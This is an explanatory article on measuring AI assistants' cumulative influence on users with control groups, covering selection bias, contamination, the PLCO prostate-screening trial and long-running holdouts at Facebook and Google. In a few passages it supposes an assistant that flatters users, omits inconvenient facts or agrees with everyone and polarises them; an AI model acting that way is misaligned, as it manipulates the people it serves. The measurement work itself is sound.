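# Control groups for measuring how AI assistants influence their users

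## What would a control group for an AI assistant measure?

A control group is a set of people who do not receive the thing being tested but are otherwise comparable to those who do. Medical researchers use one to separate a drug's effects from what would have happened anyway. A control group would serve the same purpose for AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Suppose a company wants to know how two years of using its assistant changed users' views on immigration or on how much to trust a doctor. It can survey those users today, but their views would have shifted over two years anyway because of the news and their age. The company needs to compare them with people who didn't use an assistant during those years, but most of the people it could ask have used one.

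Surveys disagree about how many American adults use AI assistants. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put the share who had used an AI platform in the past week at 65% in May 2026, or about 175.5 million people, up from 52% in the firm's February poll. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, also from February, found that only about half used chatbots at all. The share who use something weekly cannot exceed the share who ever use it, so the two surveys must be measuring somewhat different things. Some of the gap may be sampling noise, since SSRS interviews only about 1,000 people. Some of it probably comes from what respondents count as a chatbot. SSRS tracks seven platforms, and a person who comes across Meta AI inside a messaging app may not think of that as using a chatbot.

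ChatGPT alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The number of distinct people is probably lower. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2025 that they counted logins and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts could be counted twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) raised this point again.

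### Counterfactuals and random assignment

Let Y be whatever the company measures, such as agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Y(1) is the score a person would give after using the assistant, and Y(0) is the score the same person would give on the same day without having used it. The assistant's influence on that person is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

For someone who used the assistant, Y(0) is the counterfactual, or what that person would have believed without using it. Nobody can observe it, however much data the company holds, because no one can both use and not use an assistant over the same two years.

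If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, the treatment and control groups differ at the start only by luck, and luck matters less as the groups grow. Age, politics and everything nobody thought to ask about come out about even. The control group's average score is then a fair estimate of what the treatment group would have averaged without the assistant, and subtracting it from the treatment group's actual average gives an estimate of the assistant's average effect.

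Take away the coin toss and the subtraction yields something else:

average Y of users − average Y of non-users = (average effect on the users) + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0))

The second bracket is selection bias, the gap that would separate the two groups even if the assistant had never existed. It can be larger than the effect and in the opposite direction. In an invented example, people who use companion chatbots would score 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale without them, and everyone else scores 4. The chatbots lower their users' loneliness to 5. In a survey, users would score 5 and non-users 4, so chatbots would appear to make people a point lonelier even though they made their users a point less lonely.

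Even a perfect experiment can miss an effect if it compares only averages. An assistant that agrees with everybody could make people on both sides of a question more extreme without changing the average answer, so a company worried about this would also compare the spread of answers in the two groups.

A control group shows the size of an influence, but not whether it was legitimate. Suppose the treatment group ends up five points more convinced than the control group that a vaccine is safe. The assistant may have presented good evidence, which people then weighed, or it may have flattered them and left out inconvenient facts. The difference is five points in either case. To judge whether the influence was fair, someone has to read what the assistant wrote and compare it with a standard of honest persuasion.

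### Three comparisons that people confuse

"Without the assistant" has more than one meaning, and each meaning calls for different people in the control group.

| Comparison | Control group | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant against no assistant | People who use no assistant from any company | What does having an assistant do to people? |
| The current version against an older or more neutral one | Users of the other version | What did the change of version do? |
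| One behaviour on against off | Users of the same version with that behaviour switched off | What does this behaviour do? |

Comparing two versions of an assistant can give a very different result from comparing the assistant with no assistant. Imagine that a group would average 50 on an opinion question with no assistant, 56 after two years with an older version, and 57 after two years with the current one. The current version's effect is seven points, but an experiment that compares the two versions would find only one, because the other six are common to both. The company might then wrongly conclude that its assistant hardly changes anyone's opinion.

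Tests of a single behaviour are even narrower. A company could switch off memory (which carries facts about a user from one conversation to the next) for a random half of its accounts, or train a variant that agrees less readily with the user's beliefs. If memory accounts for half a point of the seven, the experiment will measure only that half point, but the company will learn about something it can change.

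An older version of the assistant is also not a neutral baseline, because it has its own slants. To say that one version is more neutral than another, researchers first need to define what counts as neutral on the question being studied, preferably before they see any results.

Comparing the assistant with no assistant most closely matches the company's original question, but it also raises the most problems about what the control group does instead. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, ran a small, well-controlled version. They gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. In one computer lab, students could use any AI tool, and ChatGPT was already open. In the other, students were not allowed to use AI, and the browser opened on Google, Wikipedia and the college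 library. Students with access to AI scored 6.3 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards, against a baseline of 56.3%.

That is the effect of AI compared with ordinary search and reading. Contractor and Reyes point out that other experiments on learning compare AI with human tutors, active classroom teaching or a professional editor's feedback. Those alternatives are harder to outperform, so a smaller effect relative to a human tutor would not contradict a larger one relative to Wikipedia.

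People who lose access to one company's assistant are likely to use another company's instead. In the Pew survey, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini. If OpenAI withheld ChatGPT from a random group for two years, many of them would presumably move to Gemini or another rival, and the experiment would measure ChatGPT's effect compared with its competitors'. That is arguably the right measure of the difference OpenAI made, but not of how assistants in general affect people. If the big assistants all influence people in the same direction, the measured difference could be near zero even though their combined influence was large.

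The choice of control group also affects how the company collects data. When the control group uses another version of the assistant, or the same version with one behaviour turned off, the company has records of both groups' conversations. People with no assistant leave no such records, so the company has to find them and ask them questions. It also has to ask its users the same questions in the same way, outside the product.

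### One conversation and two years

A control group that works well for measuring the effect of one conversation may be useless for measuring cumulative influence. The effect of one conversation is the change it makes in a person who is otherwise left alone. Cumulative influence is the total change in a person's beliefs or behaviour after months or years of use.

Suppose researchers recruit people who have used an AI assistant for two years and give a random half of them one extra conversation about nuclear power. Whatever effect the earlier use had on their views is present in both groups, so the difference between the groups measures only the effect of the extra conversation. The study by Contractor and Reyes has this structure. More than 80% of students at their college had already taken up generative AI, so most of the students in the AI-forbidden lab were presumably users going without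 it for half an hour. The result applies to a study session and does not estimate how well students would learn if they had never had AI.

To measure the effect of using an assistant for two years, an experiment needs a control group that goes without one for two years. The effect can't be extrapolated from a single conversation, because effects may fade between conversations or build on each other. People's use also changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports on a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The data end in May 2026, so the six-month figure can only come from accounts opened before December, but the direction is plausible. OpenAI also replaces the underlying model every few months. Y(1)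 after two years therefore reflects both increasing use and a series of different models, and a long experiment measures their combined effect.

### Why people who avoid assistants are not controls

The half of adults in the Pew survey who said they never use a chatbot would make a poor control group, because they tend to be older than users. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 77% of people aged 65 and over never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30. Much of the difference between users and non-users on almost any social or political question would therefore be a difference between younger and older people.

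A statistician can easily adjust for age by comparing users and non-users of the same age, but motives are harder to adjust for. Among the non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% gave concern about their personal information and 45% gave distrust of the answers. In two surveys at Brigham Young University in Utah, Steffen and Wells likewise found that most non-users worried about trusting the results, losing the human touch or the ethics of using generative AI. These attitudes to technology, privacy and authority are close to what a company would want to measure. If a survey taken on one day found that non-users were more sceptical of what they read than users, it could not show whether the assistant had made its users credulous or sceptical people had stayed away from it.

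The group of non-users is also changing. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). The people who start using AI are unlikely to be a random sample of non-users. In the Pew survey, 5% of non-users thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year, while 40% said it was not at all likely. As those more willing to start do so, those who remain probably become less like the rest of the population, so a correction that worked one year may fail the next.

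Following the same people over time is better than surveying them once. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026, *Psychological Science*) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, gives the details. The participants, half of them in the United Kingdom, could answer four surveys. Each covered the previous four months and asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and how isolated they had felt. In any one survey, between 26% and 30% reported some social use.

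The results depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, a rise in social chatbot use predicted a later rise in loneliness, and according to Hedrih, lonelier people also used chatbots more four months later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but their use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The choice of measure could therefore determine whether a reader suspects chatbots of harm or mostly sees lonely people looking for company.

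Knowing which change came first helps, but it is a weak substitute for random assignment. Something nobody measured, such as a slow depression, could lead a person first to use a chatbot and then to become more isolated. Folk and Dunn did ask about breakups, moves and other major events and found no link between these and a later increase in chatbot use, which rules out some such explanations but not all. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys, and if the loneliest dropped out more often, the estimates could be too high or too low. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

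Non-users are also imperfect controls because many of them are still exposed to AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults read the AI-written summaries above search results, while 49% use chatbots. Even if every chatbot user reads the summaries, about 11% of adults read them but never use a chatbot, which is roughly a fifth of all non-users. Contamination is exposure of the control group to what the experimenters meant to keep from it. Spillover is an effect of one person's exposure on someone else, including someone who never uses the assistant, as when a woman repeats to her brother what a chatbot told her about his medication. Both can shift the control group's answers away from the Y(0) they are supposed to measure, usually towards the answers of assistant users.

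## How much does contamination distort a result?

Contamination usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, and under a few assumptions the shrinkage follows a simple formula. Suppose a company gives a random half of its volunteers free access to an assistant and asks the other half to go without one for a year. Some of the treatment group never open it, and many of the controls carry on using an assistant anyway. Let p₁ be the share of the treatment group that uses an assistant and p₀ the share of the control group that does. Assume that using one moves everybody's answer by the same amount, e, and has no effect on people who don't use it. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected average without an assistant, a, so:

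treatment group's average = a + p₁e

control group's average = a + p₀e

difference = (p₁ − p₀) × e

The difference on the last line is the intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as assigned, regardless of what their members did. The quantity in brackets is the uptake difference. If 95% of the treatment group and 60% of the controls use an assistant, it is 0.35, and a true shift of 4 points appears as 1.4 points.

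A smaller difference is also harder to tell from luck. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / D²

where D is the difference to be detected and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. The two constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Because D is squared, the sample grows with one over the square of the uptake difference. With a standard deviation of 20 points and perfect separation between the groups, detecting a 4-point shift takes about 390 people per group. At an uptake difference of 0.35 it takes about 3,200, or eight times as many. The table keeps the treatment group's uptake at 95% and varies the controls'.

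| Controls who use an assistant | A true shift of 4 points appears as | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8 | 430 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 700 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 1,300 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 3,200 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 17,400 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 157,000 |

Recruiting more people reduces the noise but not the dilution. With 3,200 people per group, the company would have a reasonably precise estimate of 1.4 points, and it might announce that assistants barely affect anyone.

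### The PLCO prostate-screening trial

This problem arose in the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial. The prostate part tested whether regular screening prevents deaths. It mainly used the PSA test, which measures a protein in the blood that can rise with prostate cancer but also with benign conditions. *Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial* (Andriole, Crawford and colleagues, 2009) reported the first results. Between 1993 and 2001, the researchers randomised 76,693 men at ten US centres. They offered half a PSA test every year for six years and a rectal examination every year for four. The other half received usual care from their own doctors.

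Usual care already included a lot of PSA testing. About 44% of the men in each group had taken at least one test before they joined. The investigators first planned for 20% of the controls to be screened, then raised that to 38% in 1998. They found through surveys that 40% were screened in the first year and 52% in the sixth. After seven years, 50 men in the screening group and 44 controls had died of prostate cancer. Andriole and colleagues listed screening of the controls, better treatment and too short a follow-up as possible reasons for the lack of benefit.

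In 2012 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which strongly influences American family doctors, recommended against routine PSA testing, relying heavily on this trial. The urologists Shoag, Mittal and Hu challenged the contamination figure in *Reevaluating PSA Testing Rates in the PLCO Trial* (2016). They went back to the questionnaires and concluded that close to 90% of the controls had taken a PSA test before or during the trial.

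### How one questionnaire produced both 52% and 90%

The two figures measure different things. Andriole and colleagues counted a control as screened only if he had taken a PSA test within the past year as part of a routine physical examination. They chose this definition as the closest match to what men in the screening group experienced, but acknowledged that it might be too narrow. Each survey went to a new random 1% of participants. The surveys excluded the tenth of controls who had taken repeated tests before the trial, and the investigators assumed that all of these men continued to be tested every year. Among the other controls, 46% reported a routine test in the sixth year. Including the frequent testers brings the total to about 52%.

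The questionnaire also had boxes for tests one to two years ago, two to three years ago and earlier, and for tests that followed up a prostate complaint or another health problem. Shoag and colleagues counted all of these. Their figure for tests within the past year, again leaving out the frequent testers, was 56%, according to MedPage Today's *Landmark Trial Not a Measure of PSA Value* (2016). The rise from 46% presumably comes from accepting any reason for the test. More than 80% of these men reported at least one test during the trial, and including the frequent testers brings the total to nearly 90%, according to Urology Times' *Landmark prostate cancer screening trial criticized* (2016). Most of this further increase comes from the longer time window, because if about half of a group takes a test each year, and not always the same half, far more than half will have taken one after six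 years.

The 52% was a defensible estimate of the share of men screened each year, but not of the share ever tested. MedPage Today reports that the task force, the American Academy of Family Physicians and the Cochrane Library all cited it as a cumulative rate. The National Cancer Institute, which had funded the trial, wrote in *Long-Term Trial Results Show No Mortality Benefit from Annual Prostate Cancer Screening* (2012) that "more than half" of the controls had at least one screening test, which was true but a large understatement.

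Andriole replied to the 2016 letter that its data were not new, because the trial's statisticians had published a contamination analysis six years earlier. That analysis, *Assessing contamination and compliance in the prostate component* (Pinsky, Blacka and colleagues, 2010), used survey answers from 2,427 controls to estimate how many screening PSA tests each man had taken. The estimated average was 2.7 tests per control during the screening years, compared with 5.0 in the screening group. The statisticians warned that nobody could know the exact level of contamination.

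Cancer diagnoses offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Pinsky and colleagues expected about 950 prostate cancer diagnoses in each group during those years if nobody had been screened. Doctors diagnosed 2,538 in the screening group and 1,984 among the controls. Screening among the controls therefore seems to have produced nearly two thirds as many extra diagnoses as the trial's own programme did.

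The gap between the groups closed after the trial stopped offering tests. By the broad count in the 2016 letter, controls were more likely than the screening group to have had a recent test in years 7 to 13. *The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults*, a systematic review, rates the trial at high risk of bias because more controls than screened men had PSA tests. That reason fits the later years but not the six years of organised screening.

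### What the trial could still show

The investigators' main defence was that they had compared two kinds of screening. After a median follow-up of about 15 years, *Extended mortality results for prostate cancer screening in the PLCO trial*, by Pinsky, Prorok and colleagues, reported 255 prostate-cancer deaths in the screening group and 244 among the controls. They concluded that organised screening had no benefit over opportunistic screening, meaning tests that men and their doctors arrange themselves. In *Prostate Cancer* (2018), which leaves the decision to the individual for men aged 55 to 69, the USPSTF took the same view of the trial. Shoag and Hu called the results "uninterpretable" in a Weill Cornell Medicine interview, *Study Used for Prostate Cancer Screening Guidelines is Flawed, Physicians Say*. That seems too strong, because the comparison would be useful to a health service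 deciding whether to add a yearly programme to what doctors already do, though it is not much help to a man deciding between regular tests and none.

How much contamination weakened the trial depends on the definition of "tested". According to the 15-year report, an estimated 99% of the screening group and 86% of the controls took at least one test during the trial, a difference of 13 points. For yearly testing the figures are 84% and 46%, a difference of 38 points. By the dilution formula, the trial needed about 7 times as many men as one in which everyone in the screening group and no one in the control group was tested, if only yearly testing counts, and about 59 times as many if a single test is enough.

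The same figures show how large a benefit the trial could have missed. Suppose screening cuts a man's risk of dying of prostate cancer by a fraction r, and that screened and unscreened men otherwise face the same risk. Using the yearly testing rates, the ratio of deaths in the screening group to deaths among the controls should be (1 − 0.84r) / (1 − 0.46r). The observed ratio was 1.04, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.24. A ratio of 0.87 gives an r of about 0.30, so the data are compatible with screening that prevents three in ten prostate cancer deaths. With 99% and 86% in place of the yearly rates, they are compatible with a reduction of more than half. In *The impact of PLCO control arm contamination on perceived PSA screening efficacy*, Gulati, Tsodikov and colleagues (2012) simulated the trial with three models of how prostate cancer develops. They similarly concluded that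 contamination prevented the trial from showing whether screening saves lives relative to no screening.

Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017), in *Reconciling the effects of screening on prostate cancer mortality*, tried to recover that missing comparison. They combined PLCO with a European trial that had less screening among its controls and had reported a 21% fall in prostate-cancer deaths. They replaced the labels "screened" and "control" with a measure of how intensively each of the four groups was screened. This was the mean lead time, which is how much earlier men were diagnosed, on average, than they would have been without screening. One version used US diagnosis rates from 1986, just before PSA screening began, as its no-screening baseline. Three others used models of the disease.

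Each extra year of lead time was associated with a 7–9% lower risk of dying of prostate cancer. PLCO's screening group had a lead time of four years or slightly more, which corresponds to an estimated 27–32% fewer prostate cancer deaths than with no screening. The estimate based on 1986 rates was 29%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 44%.

This is a plausible estimate, but most of the evidence for it comes from Europe. The model allows each trial its own underlying death rate, so its estimate of screening's effect depends only on comparing the two groups within each trial, and in PLCO that comparison showed no benefit. In effect, Tsodikov and colleagues took a relationship found mainly in the European data and applied it to the amount of screening in PLCO. They found no sign that screening worked differently in the two trials, but acknowledged that they might have had too little data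 to detect a difference. They also had to assume that diagnosis rates without screening would have stayed constant for years. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* summarises a later PLCO follow-up, whose result moved slightly in their direction. The death rate in the screening group was 0.93 times the controls', though the interval, from 0.81 to 1.08, still includes no effect.

To copy this method, an AI company would need a measure of exposure that works in both groups, a baseline from before assistants existed, and a comparable trial with a less contaminated control group. It probably has the exposure measure, at least for its own product.

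### Dividing by the uptake difference

The usual correction is to divide the intention-to-treat effect by the uptake difference. This gives the true effect if the intention-to-treat effect equals the true effect times the uptake difference. With an intention-to-treat effect of 1.4 and an uptake difference of 0.35, the true effect is 1.4 / 0.35 = 4.

Dropping the assumption that the assistant affects everybody equally changes what the 4 means. In the example, 60% of people use an assistant whichever group they land in and 5% never do. The remaining 35% are the compliers, who use one if assigned to it and otherwise go without. Assignment changes nothing for anyone else, so the whole 1.4 points must come from the compliers, and 4 points is the average effect on them. The calculation needs four assumptions:

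- Assignment is random, and it really changes some people's use.
- Assignment affects answers only by changing whether people use an assistant. Controls who resent losing theirs, and answer differently for that reason, break this assumption.
- Nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned.
- One person's use doesn't change another person's answers.

Dividing increases the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor. With 3,200 people per group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 2.4 around the original estimate of 1.4, and from about 1.2 to 6.8 around the adjusted estimate of 4.

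Correcting for contamination by comparing people who used the assistant with those who didn't, regardless of assignment, brings back the selection bias that randomisation was meant to remove. *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* describes a trial in Quebec whose investigators reported 62% fewer prostate-cancer deaths when they compared men by the screening they received. Analysis by assignment showed no statistically significant effect. Poor compliance may have hidden a real benefit in that analysis, but the 62% difference could equally reflect healthier men turning up for screening.

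### When the division fails

Dividing by the difference in uptake is almost useless when that difference is tiny. Suppose 97% of the treatment group and 95% of the controls use an assistant. Dividing by 0.02 multiplies the company's result by 50, along with any error in it. If being in the treatment group makes people answer a survey 0.1 points higher for some unrelated reason, the corrected estimate is wrong by 5 points. The multiplier is also uncertain. With 3,200 people per group, sampling error in the uptake difference alone could put it anywhere from about 34 to 96.

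Heavy users cause a different problem, because they are least likely to give up an assistant when asked. Suppose an assistant moves the 60% who always use one by 10 points and the 35% who comply with their assignment by only 1 point. The estimated effect would be 1 point, which is correct for the compliers, but the average across all users in the treatment group is 6.7 points. A larger sample would not reveal this, because the trial has no data on heavy users without an assistant.

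The division also gives a wrong estimate when assignment changes how much people use the assistant as well as whether they use it. In PLCO, dividing by the 13-point difference in "ever tested" would attribute the effect of all the screening group's extra tests to the 13% of men who would otherwise have had none. The same error could occur in a trial that gives people free premium subscriptions to an assistant. If existing users start sending twice as many messages, their answers may shift too, and the company would wrongly attribute that shift to the people who had just started.

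Spillover also breaks the formula. Suppose using an assistant moves people by 4 points, and living among users moves non-users by 1. The treatment group's average then rises by 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85 points, and the controls' by 0.60 × 4 + 0.40 × 1 = 2.8. The difference is 1.05, and dividing by 0.35 gives 3. Those 3 points are the difference between using an assistant and not using one when assistants are widespread. Compared with a world without assistants, the effect is 4 points for users and 1 for everyone else.

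### When to tolerate contamination

Trial methodologists generally advise accepting some contamination. The main alternative is to randomise whole groups, such as clinics or towns, so that treated people and controls seldom mix. But group designs need larger samples too, because people in the same group tend to resemble each other. *Contamination in trials* (Torgerson, 2001) argues that it is often better to randomise individuals and recruit more of them. If everyone in the treatment group takes the treatment and 30% of the controls also get it, the sample needs to be only about twice as large, according to the dilution formula. *Contamination in trials of educational interventions* (Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues, 2007) simulated various forms of contamination and found that individual randomisation would usually still detect an effect more reliably than group randomisation. Estimating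 the effect among compliers also gave less biased results than the intention-to-treat comparison.

This advice comes from fields where contamination is usually mild. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers 234 articles on mental-health trials, found that typically about one in eight controls had received the treatment. With full uptake in the treatment group, that requires roughly 30% more people. A trial of assistants with 60% of its controls exposed needs eight times as many. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* also warns that a larger sample cannot correct the bias in the estimate. A company that enlarges its trial therefore still has to measure uptake accurately enough to correct the estimate by dividing by it.

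Low uptake in the treatment group weakens a comparison as much as contamination in the control group. The British CAP trial assigned 415,357 men, in groups, to receive either a single invitation to PSA screening or no invitation. Only 34% of the invited men took a valid test, while *Multi-marker risk-based screening for prostate cancer* puts screening among the controls at 10–15%. The uptake difference was therefore only about 20 points, despite the size of the trial and the group design. In the assistant example, persuading the last 5% of the treatment group to start would raise the uptake difference from 35 to 40 points and cut the required sample by almost a quarter. Persuading 5% of the control group to stop would reduce the sample by the same amount.

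## How do online platforms keep some users unexposed for years?

An online platform has more control over exposure than the PLCO investigators, who could not stop a man in the control group from asking his own doctor for a PSA test. The platform's own software determines what appears on each user's screen. Companies use this control to run holdouts, in which they withhold a product, a feature or a series of changes from a randomly chosen group of users, often for a long time. Facebook has withheld almost all ads from about one user in 200 since 2013.

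### Assigning users with a hash

A platform with a billion users doesn't have to draw names and store a list. It can use a hash function, a calculation that turns any piece of text into a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same text. Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein (2014), in *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments*, describe PlanOut, the system Facebook built for this. Applied to a holdout, it works roughly as follows:

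1. The software joins a label for the experiment to the user's ID, which gives a text such as "holdout.42".
2. It hashes the text and uses the result to put the user in one of, say, 10,000 segments.
3. The experimenters reserve some of the segments at random. Fifty of the 10,000 make a holdout of 0.5%.
4. Whenever the app is about to show something that differs between the groups, it looks up the setting for that user. Held-out users get the old setting and everyone else gets the current one.
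5. The system records the lookup, so analysts know who reached the part of the product where the groups differ.
6. Months or years later, the analysts compare the two groups' behaviour or their answers to a survey.

Because the hash never changes, a user who returns after five years is still in the same group. Without the label, the same people would be the controls in every experiment, and the effects of one experiment would carry over into the next.

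Recording the lookups makes the comparison more precise because it lets analysts compare only the users in each group who reached the feature or would have reached it. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) reports that 60% of experiments at LinkedIn affected fewer than a tenth of active users. Averaging over all active users would shrink the measured effect in those experiments at least tenfold.

A holdout exists only if the company assigns a group to the old settings and keeps those settings working. Users who are outside every experiment do not form a holdout, because under PlanOut they get the default settings, which change whenever Facebook launches something.

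### Single-feature, universal and cumulative holdouts

A single-feature holdout withholds one change from some users. LinkedIn sometimes keeps a new feature from a small share of users, such as 5%, for more than a month after everyone else has it, to see whether the effect lasts. Facebook's engineers have run a similar test, which they call a backtest. After a launch, they start a new, small experiment that assigns users to the old and new versions with equal probability. The rest of the product is the same for both groups, so the difference between them is the effect of that one change.

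A universal holdout is a group of users who receive no new features. According to *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026), online experimenters often keep such a group for a long time. Comparing this group with other users measures the combined effect of everything the company has launched since the holdout began. That effect can differ from the sum of the effects found in separate tests, because features compete for users' time and companies launch the ones that tested well, some of which did so by luck. Ten features that each added 1% to time spent in their own tests might add only 6% together.

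In a cumulative holdout, the control group stays on an old version of some part of the product while the company keeps improving the version that the treatment group gets. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, give the example of a large redesign that a company refines while the experiment runs. They write the outcome for a person at time t as Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ), where each Z is the version that person had in one period. The experiment compares using the old version throughout with using the whole series of versions that the company released. It can't show what the latest version would have done to someone who had used it from the start, or which refinement produced the effect.

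A universal holdout has the same limitation, and any long holdout from an AI assistant whose underlying model changes every few months would have it too. This may not matter to a company that wants to know the total influence of two years of use, but finding out which model to fix would also require shorter experiments on individual changes.

Companies can also withhold a safeguard from some users. Facebook gave a random group of users a newsfeed with fewer of its usual penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait. Sigerson and colleagues report that this group was more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

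### Facebook's no-ads group

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studies what is probably the best-documented long holdout. Facebook assigns 0.5% of its users to see no ads in their newsfeed. A hash of the user ID determines each person's group when they sign up, and they stay in it for as long as they use Facebook. New users keep joining both groups. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) puts the ad-free group at roughly 14.5 million people. According to slides by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, these people don't know they are in the group.

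The slides also describe the holdout as a clean control group that Facebook shields from all its experimental changes. That would make it a universal holdout, and differences between the groups could come from many things besides ads. The published article describes only the removal of ads, and an earlier version states that this was the only difference between the groups. If so, it is a single-feature holdout, although the feature is an advertising system that Facebook has presumably rebuilt many times since 2013.

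Some people in Facebook's ad-free group may have seen ads before the experiment began, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that none of them has ever seen one in their newsfeed. The experiment began in 2013, but when the researchers ran their survey in 2022, the median respondent in each group had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, so over half must have joined before it started. Still, the experiment had run for nine years by then, far longer than almost any other on a platform.

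The researchers wanted to know whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. In March and April 2022, they invited users in 13 countries to a survey and offered each respondent money to deactivate their account for a month. The amount was chosen at random from nine between $5 and $100, and respondents could only accept or refuse it. They knew that some of those who accepted would really get the offer, so they had a reason to answer honestly, since refusing a good offer meant losing the chance of the money. The researchers later emailed 381 people their offers. Of these, 170 accepted, and 113 stayed off Facebook for the month and were paid.

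One yes or no reveals little about what Facebook is worth to a person, but thousands of them show how refusals fall as the offer rises. For each group, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

ln(share who refuse / share who accept) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(offer)

At the median valuation, half refuse and half accept. The left side is then zero, so the median is exp(−β₀/β₁).

Among 53,083 respondents, the median value placed on Facebook was $31.95 a month in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The gap of about 90 cents was well within sampling error, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from ads lowering Facebook's value by $3.06 to ads raising it by $1.25. The smallest true difference that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was $3.18. This is the standard error, about $1.14, multiplied by 2.8, the sum of the two constants in the sample-size formula.

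A difference of $3.18 is only a tenth of what Facebook was worth to the median user. It also happened to be Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide at the time, though the company earned $5.12 per user in Europe and $16.10 in the US and Canada. The study could therefore have missed a loss to users about as large as what Facebook earned from its average user. The result suggests that any loss from ads is small compared with Facebook's value to users, but it doesn't rule one out.

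Ads did change how much people used Facebook. In the week before the survey, respondents with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site than those without, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The ads may have sent people to other sites or displaced more absorbing posts, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also didn't report whether years of ads had changed what people bought or believed. Comparing the same two groups could have shown this, and such comparisons are the most important use of a holdout for measuring an assistant's influence.

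Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) note in their working paper that the ad-free group could still see video ads and display ads on Facebook's website. In the 2025 version, they describe these as a very small fraction of all ads on Facebook. The group also saw ads everywhere else online, so the study only compares Facebook with and without newsfeed ads. The experiment removed ads for just one person in 200, and removing them for everyone might also change product prices and the posts available to read.

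Four of the study's seven authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, and had a financial interest in the company. A fifth, Nils Wernerfelt, was a Meta employee during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from Meta. The authors registered the 2022 survey in a public registry but not the 2013 experiment, and no ethics board reviewed the study. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but the finding suits Meta, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without Meta's cooperation.

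### How Google measured what users learn

A long experiment mixes immediate effects with learned ones. Suppose Google shows extra ads to a random group of users for several months. Those users click differently partly because the page has more ads today, and partly because they have learned over those months to trust or ignore ads, which is the kind of effect that mostly makes up cumulative influence.

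Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how Google separated the immediate effect of a change from the effect of what users learn over time. The immediate effect is often much larger than the learned one, and it shifts with the seasons and with every update to Google's systems. They found it basically impossible to remove these shifts with a statistical model, so after the months of treatment, Google gave both groups the same ads. The groups then differed only in their past treatment, so any remaining difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had learned. Google also treated both groups identically for a period before the experiment, to check that they started out alike.

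The drawback of this method is that nobody sees a result until the treatment is over. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a comparison that works during the treatment. Every day, Google picks a fresh random set of users from a large pool that normally gets the standard ads. It shows them the experimental ads for that day only, and the next day it picks again. On any given day:

learned effect = click rate of long-exposed users − click rate of that day's fresh users

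Both groups see the experimental ads on the same day, so the season and the system updates affect them alike. Only their histories differ.

The studies found that people's willingness to click on ads changes with experience. Bad ads teach them to ignore later ones, which the researchers call ad blindness, and good ads do the opposite, which they call ad sightedness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the paper in which they presented the method, attributes the change to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked, meaning how relevant each ad was and how good a page it led to. In ten experiments that changed the number or the ranking of ads, the learned effect after t days followed a curve of roughly this form:

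L(t) = L∞ × (1 − e^(−kt))

The level at which the learning settles, L∞, differed between experiments. The learning rate, k, was about the same in all of them.

Google acted on these studies in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. It also cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

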